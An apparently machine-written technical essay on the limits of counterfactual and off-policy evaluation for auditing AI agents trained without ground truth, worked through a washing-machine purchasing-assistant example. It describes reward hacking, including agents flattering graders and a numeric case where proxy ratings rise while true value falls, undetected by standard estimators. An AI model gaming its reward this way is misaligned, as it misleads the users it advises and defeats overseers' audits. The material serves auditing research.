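# Limits of counterfactual evaluation for auditing agents trained without ground truth

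## Auditing an agent when no action has a known right answer

Counterfactual evaluation uses records of how a decision-maker acted to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. It comes from fields where trying the alternative is expensive, dangerous or illegal. Doctors cannot treat last year's patients again with another drug, and a website cannot go back and show a past visitor a different advertisement. Nobody observed the alternative outcomes in these cases, but statisticians have worked out when they can estimate them from existing records.

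People who audit AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, often over many steps) run into the same problem. An auditor may suspect that an agent earns high scores in training by bad means, such as flattering its graders. To test this, the auditor has to compare what the agent did with what a different agent would have done. The comparison is fairly easy when the task has a ground truth, an independent standard of correctness such as the one right answer to a sum, but many tasks have no such standard.

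A user might ask a shopping assistant which washing machine to buy. The assistant searches several shops, compares prices and reviews, and recommends one model, though more than one recommendation could be sensible. The buyer learns only over several years whether the machine was a good choice, and never learns how the others would have performed. The developer had to train the assistant, and the auditor has to check it, without an answer key.

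### Training signals without an answer key

Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries an action and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a set of probabilities. In mathematics and programming, a computer can produce the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running the code. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks can have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. No simple program can check that quality, so developers substitute a score they can compute, called the proxy reward. The true reward is how good the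 outcome is by the overseers' standard, whether or not anyone can measure it.

One substitute is human preference. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which assigns each answer y a number r(y) such that

probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

An answer that scores much higher than its rival should win almost every comparison. Training then pushes the policy π to maximize the average score r(y) minus β · D(π, π₀), where D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π₀ and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the weakness of this method to condensing many context-dependent values into a single score. Training can exploit superficial features that went along with approval,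 such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. For example, raters who will never own the washing machine an agent recommends could approve the recommendation because it includes a confident comparison table.

Human raters are slow and costly, so developers also use language models as judges to compare or score answers in the raters' place. The judge's blind spots then carry over into the reward, as Wang and colleagues note. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that recent reliability studies found that single judges' scores depend substantially on the order and length of the answers and vary from one run to the next.

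A rubric, or written list of criteria, gives the judge a firmer basis for scoring each answer, and the score becomes the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives a case from financial services, where an agent rewrites a user's query before searching a large document collection. The quality of the rewrite depends on regulatory nuance and the institution's own terminology, so only a specialist can judge it. The judgment is a matter of degree, and specialists have too little time to grade at the scale that training requires. The proposed method therefore turns a small, fixed amount of expert judgment into criteria that a program can apply repeatedly.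 For the washing machine, a rubric might include criteria for respecting the budget and stating the running costs, but the reward will not reflect repairs if the rubric's author forgot to include them.

Developers can also train a model without outside judgment by rewarding answers that agree with its other answers. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times. The training program treats the most frequent answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest. Related methods reward confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rewards make the model's already likely answers even more likely, which helps if the answers it is initially confident in tend to be correct and hurts if they don't. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell under every such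 method, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in every tested model except one specialized in mathematics, and even that model held up only under majority voting. Another model got worse at mathematics while its training reward kept rising.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about when this kind of training works. Part of the explanation may be how training problems affect one another. In the experiments of *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), collapse grew with the number of problems, and removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented it entirely. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, which the researchers kept out of training and used afterwards to measure the damage.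 Nobody could measure the damage this way for purchasing advice, which has no known right answers. Voting also suits such advice poorly because, as He and colleagues observe, many general tasks lack a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same.

Yang and colleagues see a general trend across these signals, in which rewards that depend less on independent evidence leave more room for correlated errors and exploitation.

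### What the auditor is missing

The auditor of the purchasing assistant starts with a log. Each record contains a situation (the user's request and circumstances), an action (the assistant's recommendation) and a reward (perhaps the user's rating of the advice). The log lacks two things.

The log lacks the results of recommendations the assistant did not make. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same gap in advertising, where a website learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the logged data contain the situations and actions that the other policy would reach. If the assistant sometimes recommended each machine to similar buyers, the auditor can learn about each recommendation from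 the buyers who received it, but the log holds no direct evidence about a machine the assistant never recommended.

The log also lacks a trustworthy measure of how good the results were. This valuation problem would remain even if the auditor could watch every alternative play out. Wang and colleagues describe it as the gap between each output's true reward and proxy reward. Training that finds outputs with a large gap can produce reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls below that of a reference policy, such as an earlier version of the agent that the developers trust.

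Each problem can occur without the other. A log with thousands of buyers for every machine on the market would have excellent coverage, but valuation would be poor if users gave all their ratings within a minute of reading the advice. Conversely, an auditor with a panel of repair engineers who could judge any washing machine after five years of use could value results, but would have none for the machines that nobody bought. An auditor with both problems therefore needs both more varied data and better judges.

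Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, note that standard methods assume evaluators cannot run the alternative policy, whereas with language models, generating text is cheap and grading it well is expensive. The auditor can have another model write a thousand alternative recommendations. This closes the coverage gap for the text of the advice, but not for what buyers would have done with it.

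The auditor must also settle whether the question is about an average or a single case. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, contrast two questions from medicine: whether new patients will do better on treatment A than on treatment B, and whether a particular patient, already treated, would have improved if the doctors had acted differently. The first concerns an average, and any new patients from the same population can be used to answer it. The second requires holding fixed everything peculiar to that patient, including causes that no one recorded, so it needs strictly stronger assumptions, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains. An auditor can estimate an average to find out whether the assistant serves buyers badly on the whole, but even a good estimate does not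 settle the case of one buyer who wants compensation for a bad machine.

### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average reward of a target policy from data collected under a different policy, the logging policy. In situation x, the target policy takes action a with probability π(a|x), and the logging policy takes it with probability μ(a|x). The log contains n records, each with a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ.

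**Importance weighting** keeps the logged rewards and changes how much each one counts. The importance weight of a record is the probability of its action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

If the target policy would take an action three times as often as the logging policy, that action counts three times. The estimate is correct on average if the auditor knows the logging probabilities and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Its drawback is high variance, because an action that the logging policy rarely took but the target policy favors gets a huge weight, and a few such records can dominate the total. The weight of a trajectory, a complete sequence of situations, actions and rewards, is the product of the weights at every step. *On the Statistical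 Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that the variance of these products may grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

**A fitted outcome model** takes the opposite approach. The auditor uses the log to fit a function q(x, a) that predicts the reward of any action in any situation, and then averages the predictions over the actions that the target policy would choose:

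estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a)

This tends to give steadier estimates, but they carry over any error in q. Dudík and colleagues explain that such errors are likely to matter because the model is usually fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate for actions that the policy seldom takes and poor for those it takes most often.

**The doubly robust estimator** combines the two. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the importance weights to correct the prediction wherever a logged reward shows it to be wrong:

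estimate = (1/n) Σ [ q(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here q(xᵢ, π) is the model's average prediction for the target policy in situation xᵢ. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the outcome model or the logging probabilities are right. In the experiments of Dudík and colleagues, it was more accurate than either of the methods it combines. However, using several estimators does not guarantee that an auditor will catch a mistake. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) describes a simulated medical task in which the researchers built the target policy to be worse than the logging policy. The target policy still scored higher under both a form of importance weighting and a model-based estimate.

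To judge how far to trust a weighted estimate, practitioners usually compute the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size approximates the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. It is n if all weights are equal and 1 if one record has all the weight. When the weights average 1, it equals n / (1 + the variance of the weights), so it shrinks as the two policies become more different. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that the formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to defend as more than a rule of thumb.

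### A two-option example

Suppose the assistant can recommend only a basic washing machine (A) or a premium one (B), and all requests are alike. The auditor has 1,000 records from an earlier version of the assistant and wants to know the value of a newly trained version. A recommendation succeeds if the user rates it helpful.

| | A (basic) | B (premium) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version (logging policy) | 90% | 10% |
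| New version (target policy) | 10% | 90% |
| Importance weight | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 |
| Typical records in the log | 900 | 100 |
| Success rate | 50% | 70% |

The new version's value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68, against 0.52 for the earlier one. Importance weighting recovers this from the log. The 450 successes with A count one ninth each, for a total of 50, and the 70 successes with B count nine each, for a total of 630. Dividing the combined 680 by 1,000 records gives 0.68. A fitted outcome model gives the same figure by learning success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 and averaging them in the new proportions. If the model wrongly predicts 0.6 for B, its estimate falls to 0.59. The doubly robust estimator corrects this using the 100 records with B, each with a weight of 9 and an average error of 0.1. They add 90 / 1,000 = 0.09, which brings the estimate back to 0.68.

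The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 8,111, or about 123. Nearly all the information about the new version comes from the 100 records with B.

The figure of 123 is still too high for plain importance weighting. In *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014) split the method's error into noise in the rewards and chance variation in how often each action appears in the log. They prove that only the noise limits how small any estimator's error can be. In the example, the chance variation makes up two thirds of the variance. If B appears 110 times instead of 100, with the same success rate, importance weighting gives 0.74, while the fitted model still gives 0.68. By their formulas, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 42 live trials of the new version, and the fitted model's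 estimate is about as precise as one from 127.

In realistic text generation, the effective sample size can be far more misleading. Landesberg and Narayan compared five language-model policies on 4,961 user prompts, using a log from one of them. For the three policies that differed most from the logging policy, a smoothing procedure raised the effective sample size from under 1 percent of the records to over 80 percent. The weighted estimates still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Smoothing made the weights more even but added no records of the responses that the other policies typically write. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. For a copy of the logging policy, the effective sample size should have been close to 100 percent but was 26 percent. Generating fresh responses and scoring them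 with a calibrated AI judge ordered 94 percent of the pairs correctly.

The discussion so far concerns coverage. The same washing-machine log can illustrate valuation if its numbers stay the same but the ratings measure only a proxy reward. In this case, 70 percent of users like being told to buy the premium machine, but it is a good purchase for only 30 percent of users, so B's proxy reward is 0.70 and its true reward is 0.30. For A, both rewards are 0.50. The new version's true reward is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32, down from 0.48 for the earlier version. Training also raised the proxy reward from 0.52 to 0.68, so this is reward hacking by the definition above.

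Importance weighting, the fitted model and the doubly robust estimator all still give an estimate of 0.68, because the ratings in the log have not changed. The effective sample size is still 123, because the weights depend only on how often each version recommends each machine. Double robustness doesn't help, because it protects against a wrong outcome model or wrong logging probabilities, and here both are right about the ratings. More data would make matters worse in one respect, by giving a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 100,000 records, the fitted model's 95 percent interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.69.

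A sample of true rewards would expose the discrepancy. If the auditor could learn how 50 of the purchases of B turned out, they would find about 15 good outcomes against 35 favorable ratings. Landesberg and Narayan build their method around such a check. They use a small set of expensive labels to learn how a cheap judge's scores translate into quality under the logging policy. They then use 50 to 200 more labels per target policy to test whether the translation still holds. It held for three of their policies. For a fourth, deliberately unhelpful one, it overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test caught the error.

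The expensive labels in that experiment were scores from a stronger AI model, GPT-5, so the result shows that an expensive judge can reveal errors in a cheaper one, but not that the expensive judge was right. A separate experiment on programming tasks used unit tests to check the judge's scores. GPT-4o-mini, judging its own programs, overrated them by 0.065 even after calibration. The auditor of a purchasing assistant has no unit tests, and labels that could serve the same purpose may take years to arrive.

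## How missing data and long action sequences limit estimates

Even with trustworthy rewards, an auditor can estimate the target policy's value only as accurately as the log's coverage allows. The best achievable accuracy falls when the logging policy rarely took the actions that the target policy favors, and it can fall much faster when each trajectory contains many decisions.

### A limit on every estimator

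Li and colleagues, who split the error of importance weighting into reward noise and chance variation, also prove a lower bound that applies to every possible estimator. It concerns a single decision with a finite set of actions:

worst-case mean squared error ≥ ¼ · max( R_max² · max_B π(B)² · p_{B,n} , V₁ / n )

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true value, taken over many logs of the same size. The worst case is the environment in which the estimator does worst, among all environments that respect the limits on rewards listed here:

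- n is the number of records.
- R_max is the highest average reward that an action can have. The lowest is 0.
- B is any group of actions. The inner maximum picks the group that causes the most trouble.
- π(B) is the probability that the target policy takes an action from B.
- p_{B,n} is the probability that none of the n records contains an action from B. It equals (1 − μ(B))ⁿ, where μ(B) is the probability that the logging policy takes an action from B.
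- V₁ is the reward noise after weighting. It equals Σₐ π(a)² σ²(a) / μ(a), where σ²(a) is the largest variance that the reward of action a can have.

The first term inside the maximum comes from comparing two worlds that differ only in the average reward for actions in B, which is 0 in one and R_max in the other. The target policy's value differs between them by π(B) · R_max. With probability p_{B,n}, the log contains no action from B. Both worlds then produce the same data, so any estimate is off by at least half the difference in at least one of them. Squaring half the difference gives ¼ · π(B)² · R_max², and multiplying by p_{B,n} gives the bound. The V₁ term comes from worlds whose average rewards differ so little that noise obscures which one produced the log.

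An auditor might worry about one group of recommendations, such as machines from a seller that may be manipulating the ratings. Suppose the earlier assistant recommended these machines 0.1 percent of the time, and the new one recommends them 20 percent of the time. The chance that 1,000 records from the earlier assistant contain no such recommendation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The first term is then ¼ × 0.2² × 0.37, or about 0.0037. Taking the square root gives a worst-case root mean squared error of at least about 0.06, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

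The table shows how both terms change as the log grows, assuming the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the suspect recommendations count as a single action.

| Records | Chance of no suspect action in the log | Minimum error from missing actions | Minimum error from reward noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0007 | 0.016 |

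Missing actions are the larger problem up to a little over 2,000 records. Beyond that, noise is the larger problem, because even a log of 10,000 records contains only about ten suspect recommendations, and an auditor has to judge a fifth of the new assistant's behavior from those ten. If the earlier assistant never made such recommendations, the chance in the second column stays at 100 percent and the minimum error stays at 0.10 however large the log is, and the data can only narrow the value to a range.

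The bound is worse when there are many possible actions. Li and colleagues show that if the number of records is no more than the square root of the number of actions, there is always a target policy whose value no method can estimate accurately. For example, with 10,000 possible answers and 100 records, the logging policy gives one of its 100 least likely answers at most 1 percent of the time. There is at least a 37 percent chance that the log contains none of them, so the worst-case error for a target policy that gives only those answers is at least 0.30.

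A language model can write far more than 10,000 different answers to a request. However, the bound allows each answer's reward to be unrelated to the others, whereas two recommendations that differ by a comma will surely turn out about equally well. A fitted outcome model gets its advantage from regularities like this. Yin and colleagues report that plain importance weighting is already as good as the worst case allows when there are many possible situations and nothing is assumed about average rewards.

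### How weights multiply over steps

Li and colleagues extend their bound to sequences of decisions by treating a whole trajectory as one action. The probabilities of the steps then multiply. Suppose a bad strategy needs three particular choices in a row, and the logging policy makes each one 10 percent of the time. The complete strategy appears in 0.1 percent of trajectories, as often as the suspect recommendations above. If it needs six such choices, it appears in one trajectory per million, and a log of 1,000 trajectories has a 99.9 percent chance of not containing it.

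Importance weights multiply along a trajectory. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of the trajectory is the product of the mean squared weights of the steps. The effective sample size is roughly n, the number of trajectories, divided by that product.

Suppose the mean squared weight is 1.1 at each step. This is a mild difference between policies, such as when the logging policy chooses between two options with equal probability and the target policy chooses them 66 and 34 percent of the time. With 2,000 records, the effective sample size is about 1,818 after one step and 771 after 10. After 50 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and the effective sample size is 17. After 100 steps, it is less than one. The two versions of the assistant in the washing-machine example differed much more, with a mean squared weight of 8.1. Three decisions like that would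 reduce the effective sample size from 2,000 to less than four.

The log may not reveal how much the weights vary. In the 50-step example with two options, the median trajectory has a weight of only 0.07, and more than half of the total weight belongs to the 1.6 percent of trajectories in which the logging policy chose the target policy's preferred option at least 33 times. A log of 2,000 trajectories would contain about 33 of these on average, but a log of 50 has about a 44 percent chance of containing none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the weight of a long trajectory is approximately log-normal, so most weights are tiny and a few are enormous. It also describes a simulation of 100,000 episodes in which the measured spread of the weights was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true spread can only rise with length. The measurement was too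 low because the trajectories responsible for most of the spread were too rare to appear in the simulation.

A language model takes a long sequence of actions even when it appears to make one decision. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a 500-token recommendation is a sequence of 500 choices. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that the weight of a full answer is the product of its token weights and becomes numerically unstable for long answers. Training methods usually avoid the product by correcting each token separately, but this approximation leaves out how a different early token would have changed the text that followed.

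A more varied log doesn't solve this problem for importance weighting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers a logging policy that chooses uniformly at random, which explores as evenly as possible, and a target policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation. With two options at each of 10 steps, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the target policy throughout. All the others get a weight of zero, even those that differ at a single step. Intuitively, a moderately large log of this kind contains enough information to evaluate any policy, but importance weighting discards most of it.

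### When a correct model is not enough

A fitted outcome model can use the partial matches. For a sequence of decisions, the auditor usually fits the model backward, first predicting the reward at the last step, then using those predictions to estimate the value of each choice at the step before, and so on back to the first step. Errors in the predictions for later steps carry over into the estimates for earlier ones.

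Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that evaluating a policy from logged data can require a very large number of samples even under favorable assumptions. They describe each situation and action by d numbers, called features, and assume that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, so the auditor has the right form of model. They also assume the best possible feature coverage, meaning that the log varies as much as it can in every direction of feature space. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression would work well for a single decision, but with H decisions any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

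The proof uses an environment with H levels. Each level has d/2 ordinary situations, which the log covers evenly, and one special situation, for which the log records no actions. The features of the special situation are the sum of the ordinary ones divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, the special situation must be worth √(d/2) times as much as an ordinary one. Ordinary situations can lead to the special situation at the next level, so they inherit its value, and the multiplication repeats at every level. The target policy visits only special situations.

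With d = 8 and H = 10, the multiplier is 2 per level, or 1,024 over the whole sequence. The only informative rewards in the log are at the last level, and each is either +1 or −1. The target policy is worth 0 if those rewards average 0, and 1 if they average 1/1,024. Telling those averages apart takes on the order of a million samples, or a trillion with 20 levels. The features cover every direction, but the log is missing the situations that matter, and extrapolating to them magnifies a tiny error until it covers the whole range of possible answers.

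One objection to this proof is that its log need not come from any actual policy. Wang and colleagues answer it with another exponential bound, for logs produced by a single fixed policy, but that result assumes less about which values the model can represent.

They also identify two conditions that prevent the explosion. Either the log must be close to what the target policy would experience, or the model must satisfy a stronger requirement called completeness. Completeness means that if the auditor takes any value function the model can express and computes what it implies for the step before, the model can express the result too. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that under completeness the error is about

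H² · √((1 + χ²) / N)

where N is the number of logged steps and χ² is a version of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the target policy's experience is from the log. Their version counts only the differences that the model's functions can register, so it can be much smaller than the largest importance weight. For a given χ², doubling the horizon multiplies this error by four.

Making a model more flexible is not a reliable way to achieve completeness. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that adding functions to a model never stops it from representing the true values, but can break completeness because the implications of the new functions may fall outside the model.

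### Worst cases and typical cases

A lower bound of this kind shows that every estimator has a large error in at least one environment that the assumptions allow, so no method can guarantee a smaller error in all of them. It does not show that the error is large in most of these environments, or in the one the auditor is studying.

In the example of the suspect recommendations, the worst case allows their average reward to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the auditor knows from other evidence that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the minimum error after 1,000 records falls from 0.06 to 0.012. An estimator that assumes 0.5 might even be exactly right. But the auditor can't check that assumption from a log without such recommendations, so they need a reason from outside the log to believe it.

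The environment of Wang and colleagues is also a special case, because every level has a situation that multiplies values and never appears in the data. The proof does not imply that a purchasing assistant's logs have this structure, but it does show that a good linear fit and varied features are not enough to rule it out.

In the 50-step calculation, the effective sample falls to 17 in every environment where the step weights are independent and have a mean square of 1.1, not just in the worst case. But the calculation applies only to estimators that multiply weights along the trajectory. Yin and colleagues also review bounds on the unavoidable error in a particular environment, rather than in the hardest environment imaginable. These bounds are more informative about typical cases, but an auditor can only estimate them from the same log. The economics simulation shows how such an estimate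 can look reassuring because the important trajectories are missing.

### How Markov structure removes the exponential cost

Multiplying weights is unnecessary if the past affects the future only through the present situation. An environment is Markov if the current situation and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of what came before. It is time-invariant if those probabilities are the same at every step. A board game is Markov if the position on the board contains everything relevant to the rest of the game.

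Marginalized importance sampling uses this structure. It compares how often the two policies reach each situation, without asking by which route:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ [ d_t^π(sᵢₜ) / d_t^μ(sᵢₜ) ] · r̂ₜ(sᵢₜ)

Here sᵢₜ is the situation at step t of trajectory i, and d_t^π(s) and d_t^μ(s) are the probabilities that the target and logging policies are in situation s at step t. The estimated average reward that the target policy earns in that situation at step t is r̂ₜ(s). The auditor gets d_t^μ by counting. To get d_t^π, the auditor estimates from the log where each action leads, then works forward from the starting situations using the target policy's choices. Two trajectories that reach the same situation by different routes both contribute to the estimates for that situation.

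The gain can be more than a hundredfold. Suppose that the choices in the 50-step example don't affect later situations. The correct weight for each reward is then the weight of that step alone, which has a mean square of 1.1. The 2,000 records give an effective sample size of about 1,818 at every step, compared with 17 for whole trajectories.

Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a version of the method for finite sets of situations and actions has a mean squared error that grows with H²/n. They also prove that no unbiased estimator can do better in large samples. The method doesn't need the logging probabilities, which can be unreliable for language models, but the logging policy must visit every situation the target policy would reach. Yin and Wang acknowledge that their setting is relatively far from real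 applications, which may have hidden or continuous situations.

In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) work out how much each assumption contributes. They consider N trajectories of T steps each and a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

| What the auditor assumes | Weight that governs the error | Best mean squared error | Main condition |
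|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history may matter | Product of all step weights so far | Proportional to 1/N | The product grows more slowly than γ⁻ᵗ |
| Markov, but the rules may change over time | Ratio of the chances of reaching a situation and action at step t | Proportional to 1/N | The ratio grows more slowly than γ⁻ᵗ |
| Markov and time-invariant | Ratio of long-run visiting frequencies | Proportional to 1/(N·T) | The ratio stays bounded and the process gradually forgets its past |

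Under the last set of assumptions, every step counts as an observation, so 2,000 trajectories of 50 steps provide 100,000 observations, and even a single very long trajectory can be enough. Without the Markov assumption, exponential growth in error also affects estimators other than importance weighting. If the policies differ too much relative to the discount factor γ, the error bound becomes infinite for all regular estimators, meaning those that don't change abruptly when the environment changes by an undetectable amount. With a mean squared weight of 1.1 per step and persistent noise, the bound becomes infinite once γ exceeds about 0.95.

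Kallus and Uehara add that an estimator designed for environments with memory has the higher variance even if the environment happens to be Markov. The auditor must therefore assume the environment is Markov to get the lower variance, and will get a misleading answer if that assumption is false.

The policies must also still overlap. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue in which the target policy attracts more customers than the logging policy did. Very long lines become disproportionately more common, and the ratio of how often the two policies produce a line of a given length has no upper limit. They show that capping the largest weights keeps the estimate usable, but if the ratio is extreme enough, accuracy improves more slowly than usual as the trajectory gets longer.

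*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) applies marginalized importance sampling to audits and addresses gaps in coverage by collecting a few new trajectories, or probes, chosen to reduce the mean squared weight of the combined data. In the suspect recommendations example, this number is about 41, so 1,000 records are only as informative as about 25. Adding fifty trials that deliberately make suspect recommendations would lower it to about 1.5, making the combined data as informative as about 700 records. Fifty more records from the old assistant would probably contain no suspect recommendations. In longer tasks, a probe has to reach the neglected situations through actions that the environment permits, and the method accounts for this when choosing probes. It gave more accurate estimates than logs alone in two simulated control tasks and in a driving study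 based on real traffic logs. The analysis assumes Markov situations throughout.

### Agents that use their whole history

Language-model agents do not fit that assumption easily. A purchasing assistant, for example, reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier searches and remarks, before choosing the next step. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines the target policy as a rule that takes the history of observations and returns probabilities for the next piece of text.

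The auditor could restore the Markov property by defining the situation as the entire history. The situation then contains everything relevant, but marginalized importance sampling loses its advantage, because different routes never lead to the same history and the auditor cannot pool their records. The probability of a history is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave the product of the step weights. In the 50-step example, the auditor again has only 17 effective records.

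Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that the difficulty extends beyond this one construction. They study environments with a hidden state that the agent sees only through observations. They call a method model-free if it uses the target policy's action choices only for histories in the log. This class includes importance weighting, the usual backward-fitted outcome models and marginalized importance sampling. No model-free method can evaluate every history-dependent target policy with a sample size that grows only polynomially with the horizon and the coverage measures, even if the logging policy ignores history and each observation reveals the hidden state.

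Their proof uses an environment with just one possible state at every step before the last, so the agent's memory alone can cause the problem. With two actions and 30 steps, there are about a billion possible action sequences, and the target policy may behave differently after each. A log of any practical size covers only a tiny share of them. Avoiding this problem through Markov structure therefore requires a manageable summary of the history that captures everything relevant to both the environment and the agent's choices. Such a summary might exist for an agent that uses only its last few observations, although Zhang and Jiang note that existing guarantees weaken quickly as the number of observations grows.

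An auditor with access to the agent can show it any history and see what it does, which model-free methods do not do. Zhang and Jiang use this access by fitting a model of the environment to the log and running the target policy inside it. The number of samples needed is then polynomial if the logging policy ignores history or each observation is informative enough about the hidden state. This result also requires that the true environment be among the candidate models and that the log cover the hidden states well. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* similarly uses a learned simulator to generate what the target agent would encounter. This avoids importance weights, but any error in the simulated responses of users and websites carries over into the estimate.

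For a purchasing assistant, the earlier version that produced the log probably also used its history, so the guarantee depends on what each observation reveals. If a buyer's latest message makes the budget and priorities reasonably clear, the positive result could apply. If they become clear only from complaints several messages later, Zhang and Jiang leave the case open but conjecture that it is intractable even for methods that model the environment.

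## Questions that logged data cannot settle at any sample size

The sampling errors described so far shrink as the log grows, but some gaps in the auditor's knowledge remain. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from limited data and imperfect models, from causal unidentifiability, where even infinite data would not determine the effect of an action. When an effect is unidentifiable, the auditor can only work out the range of values consistent with the data, an approach called partial identification. Narrowing that range requires assumptions that the log cannot confirm.

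### Actions that never appear in the log

In the example of the suspect seller, suppose the earlier assistant never recommended the seller's machines. The new one recommends them to 20 percent of buyers, and rewards run from 0 to 1. If the new assistant's other recommendations succeed 60 percent of the time, they contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to its value, and the log is enough to establish this. The suspect recommendations could contribute anything from 0 to 0.2, so the total lies between 0.48 and 0.68. More records would make the 0.48 more precise, but the range would still be 0.2 wide.

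Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that an action has similar average results in similar situations. Let q(x, a) be the average reward of action a in situation x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two situations. The assumption is

|q(x, a) − q(x′, a)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where L limits how fast the average reward can change. Each situation in which the log contains the action then limits what the action could have achieved elsewhere, and the auditor keeps the tightest of these limits.

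This assumption helps only if the log contains the action in some situations. Suppose the earlier assistant did recommend the seller's machines, but only to buyers with budgets above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of those budgets. The new assistant also recommends them to buyers with a budget of 0.3, who make up 20 percent of all buyers. The nearest logged budgets are 0.2 away. With L = 1, the success rate for the new buyers lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the width of the range for the new assistant's overall value shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. With L = 5, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the assumption doesn't help.

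If the earlier assistant never recommended the seller's machines to anyone, the auditor would have to assume that those machines perform much like other sellers' machines. That assumption is hard to justify for a seller suspected of manipulating ratings.

Khan and colleagues tested their method on visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen featured articles at random. They kept only the records that a more selective policy could have produced, then evaluated policies that sometimes showed articles the selective policy would have withheld. With L = 1, the method's ranges for the policies' values were 73.5 to 91.5 percent narrower than ranges computed from the reward limits alone. With larger values of L, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95 percent interval from the original random records. A fitted outcome model used alone overestimated the policies' value.

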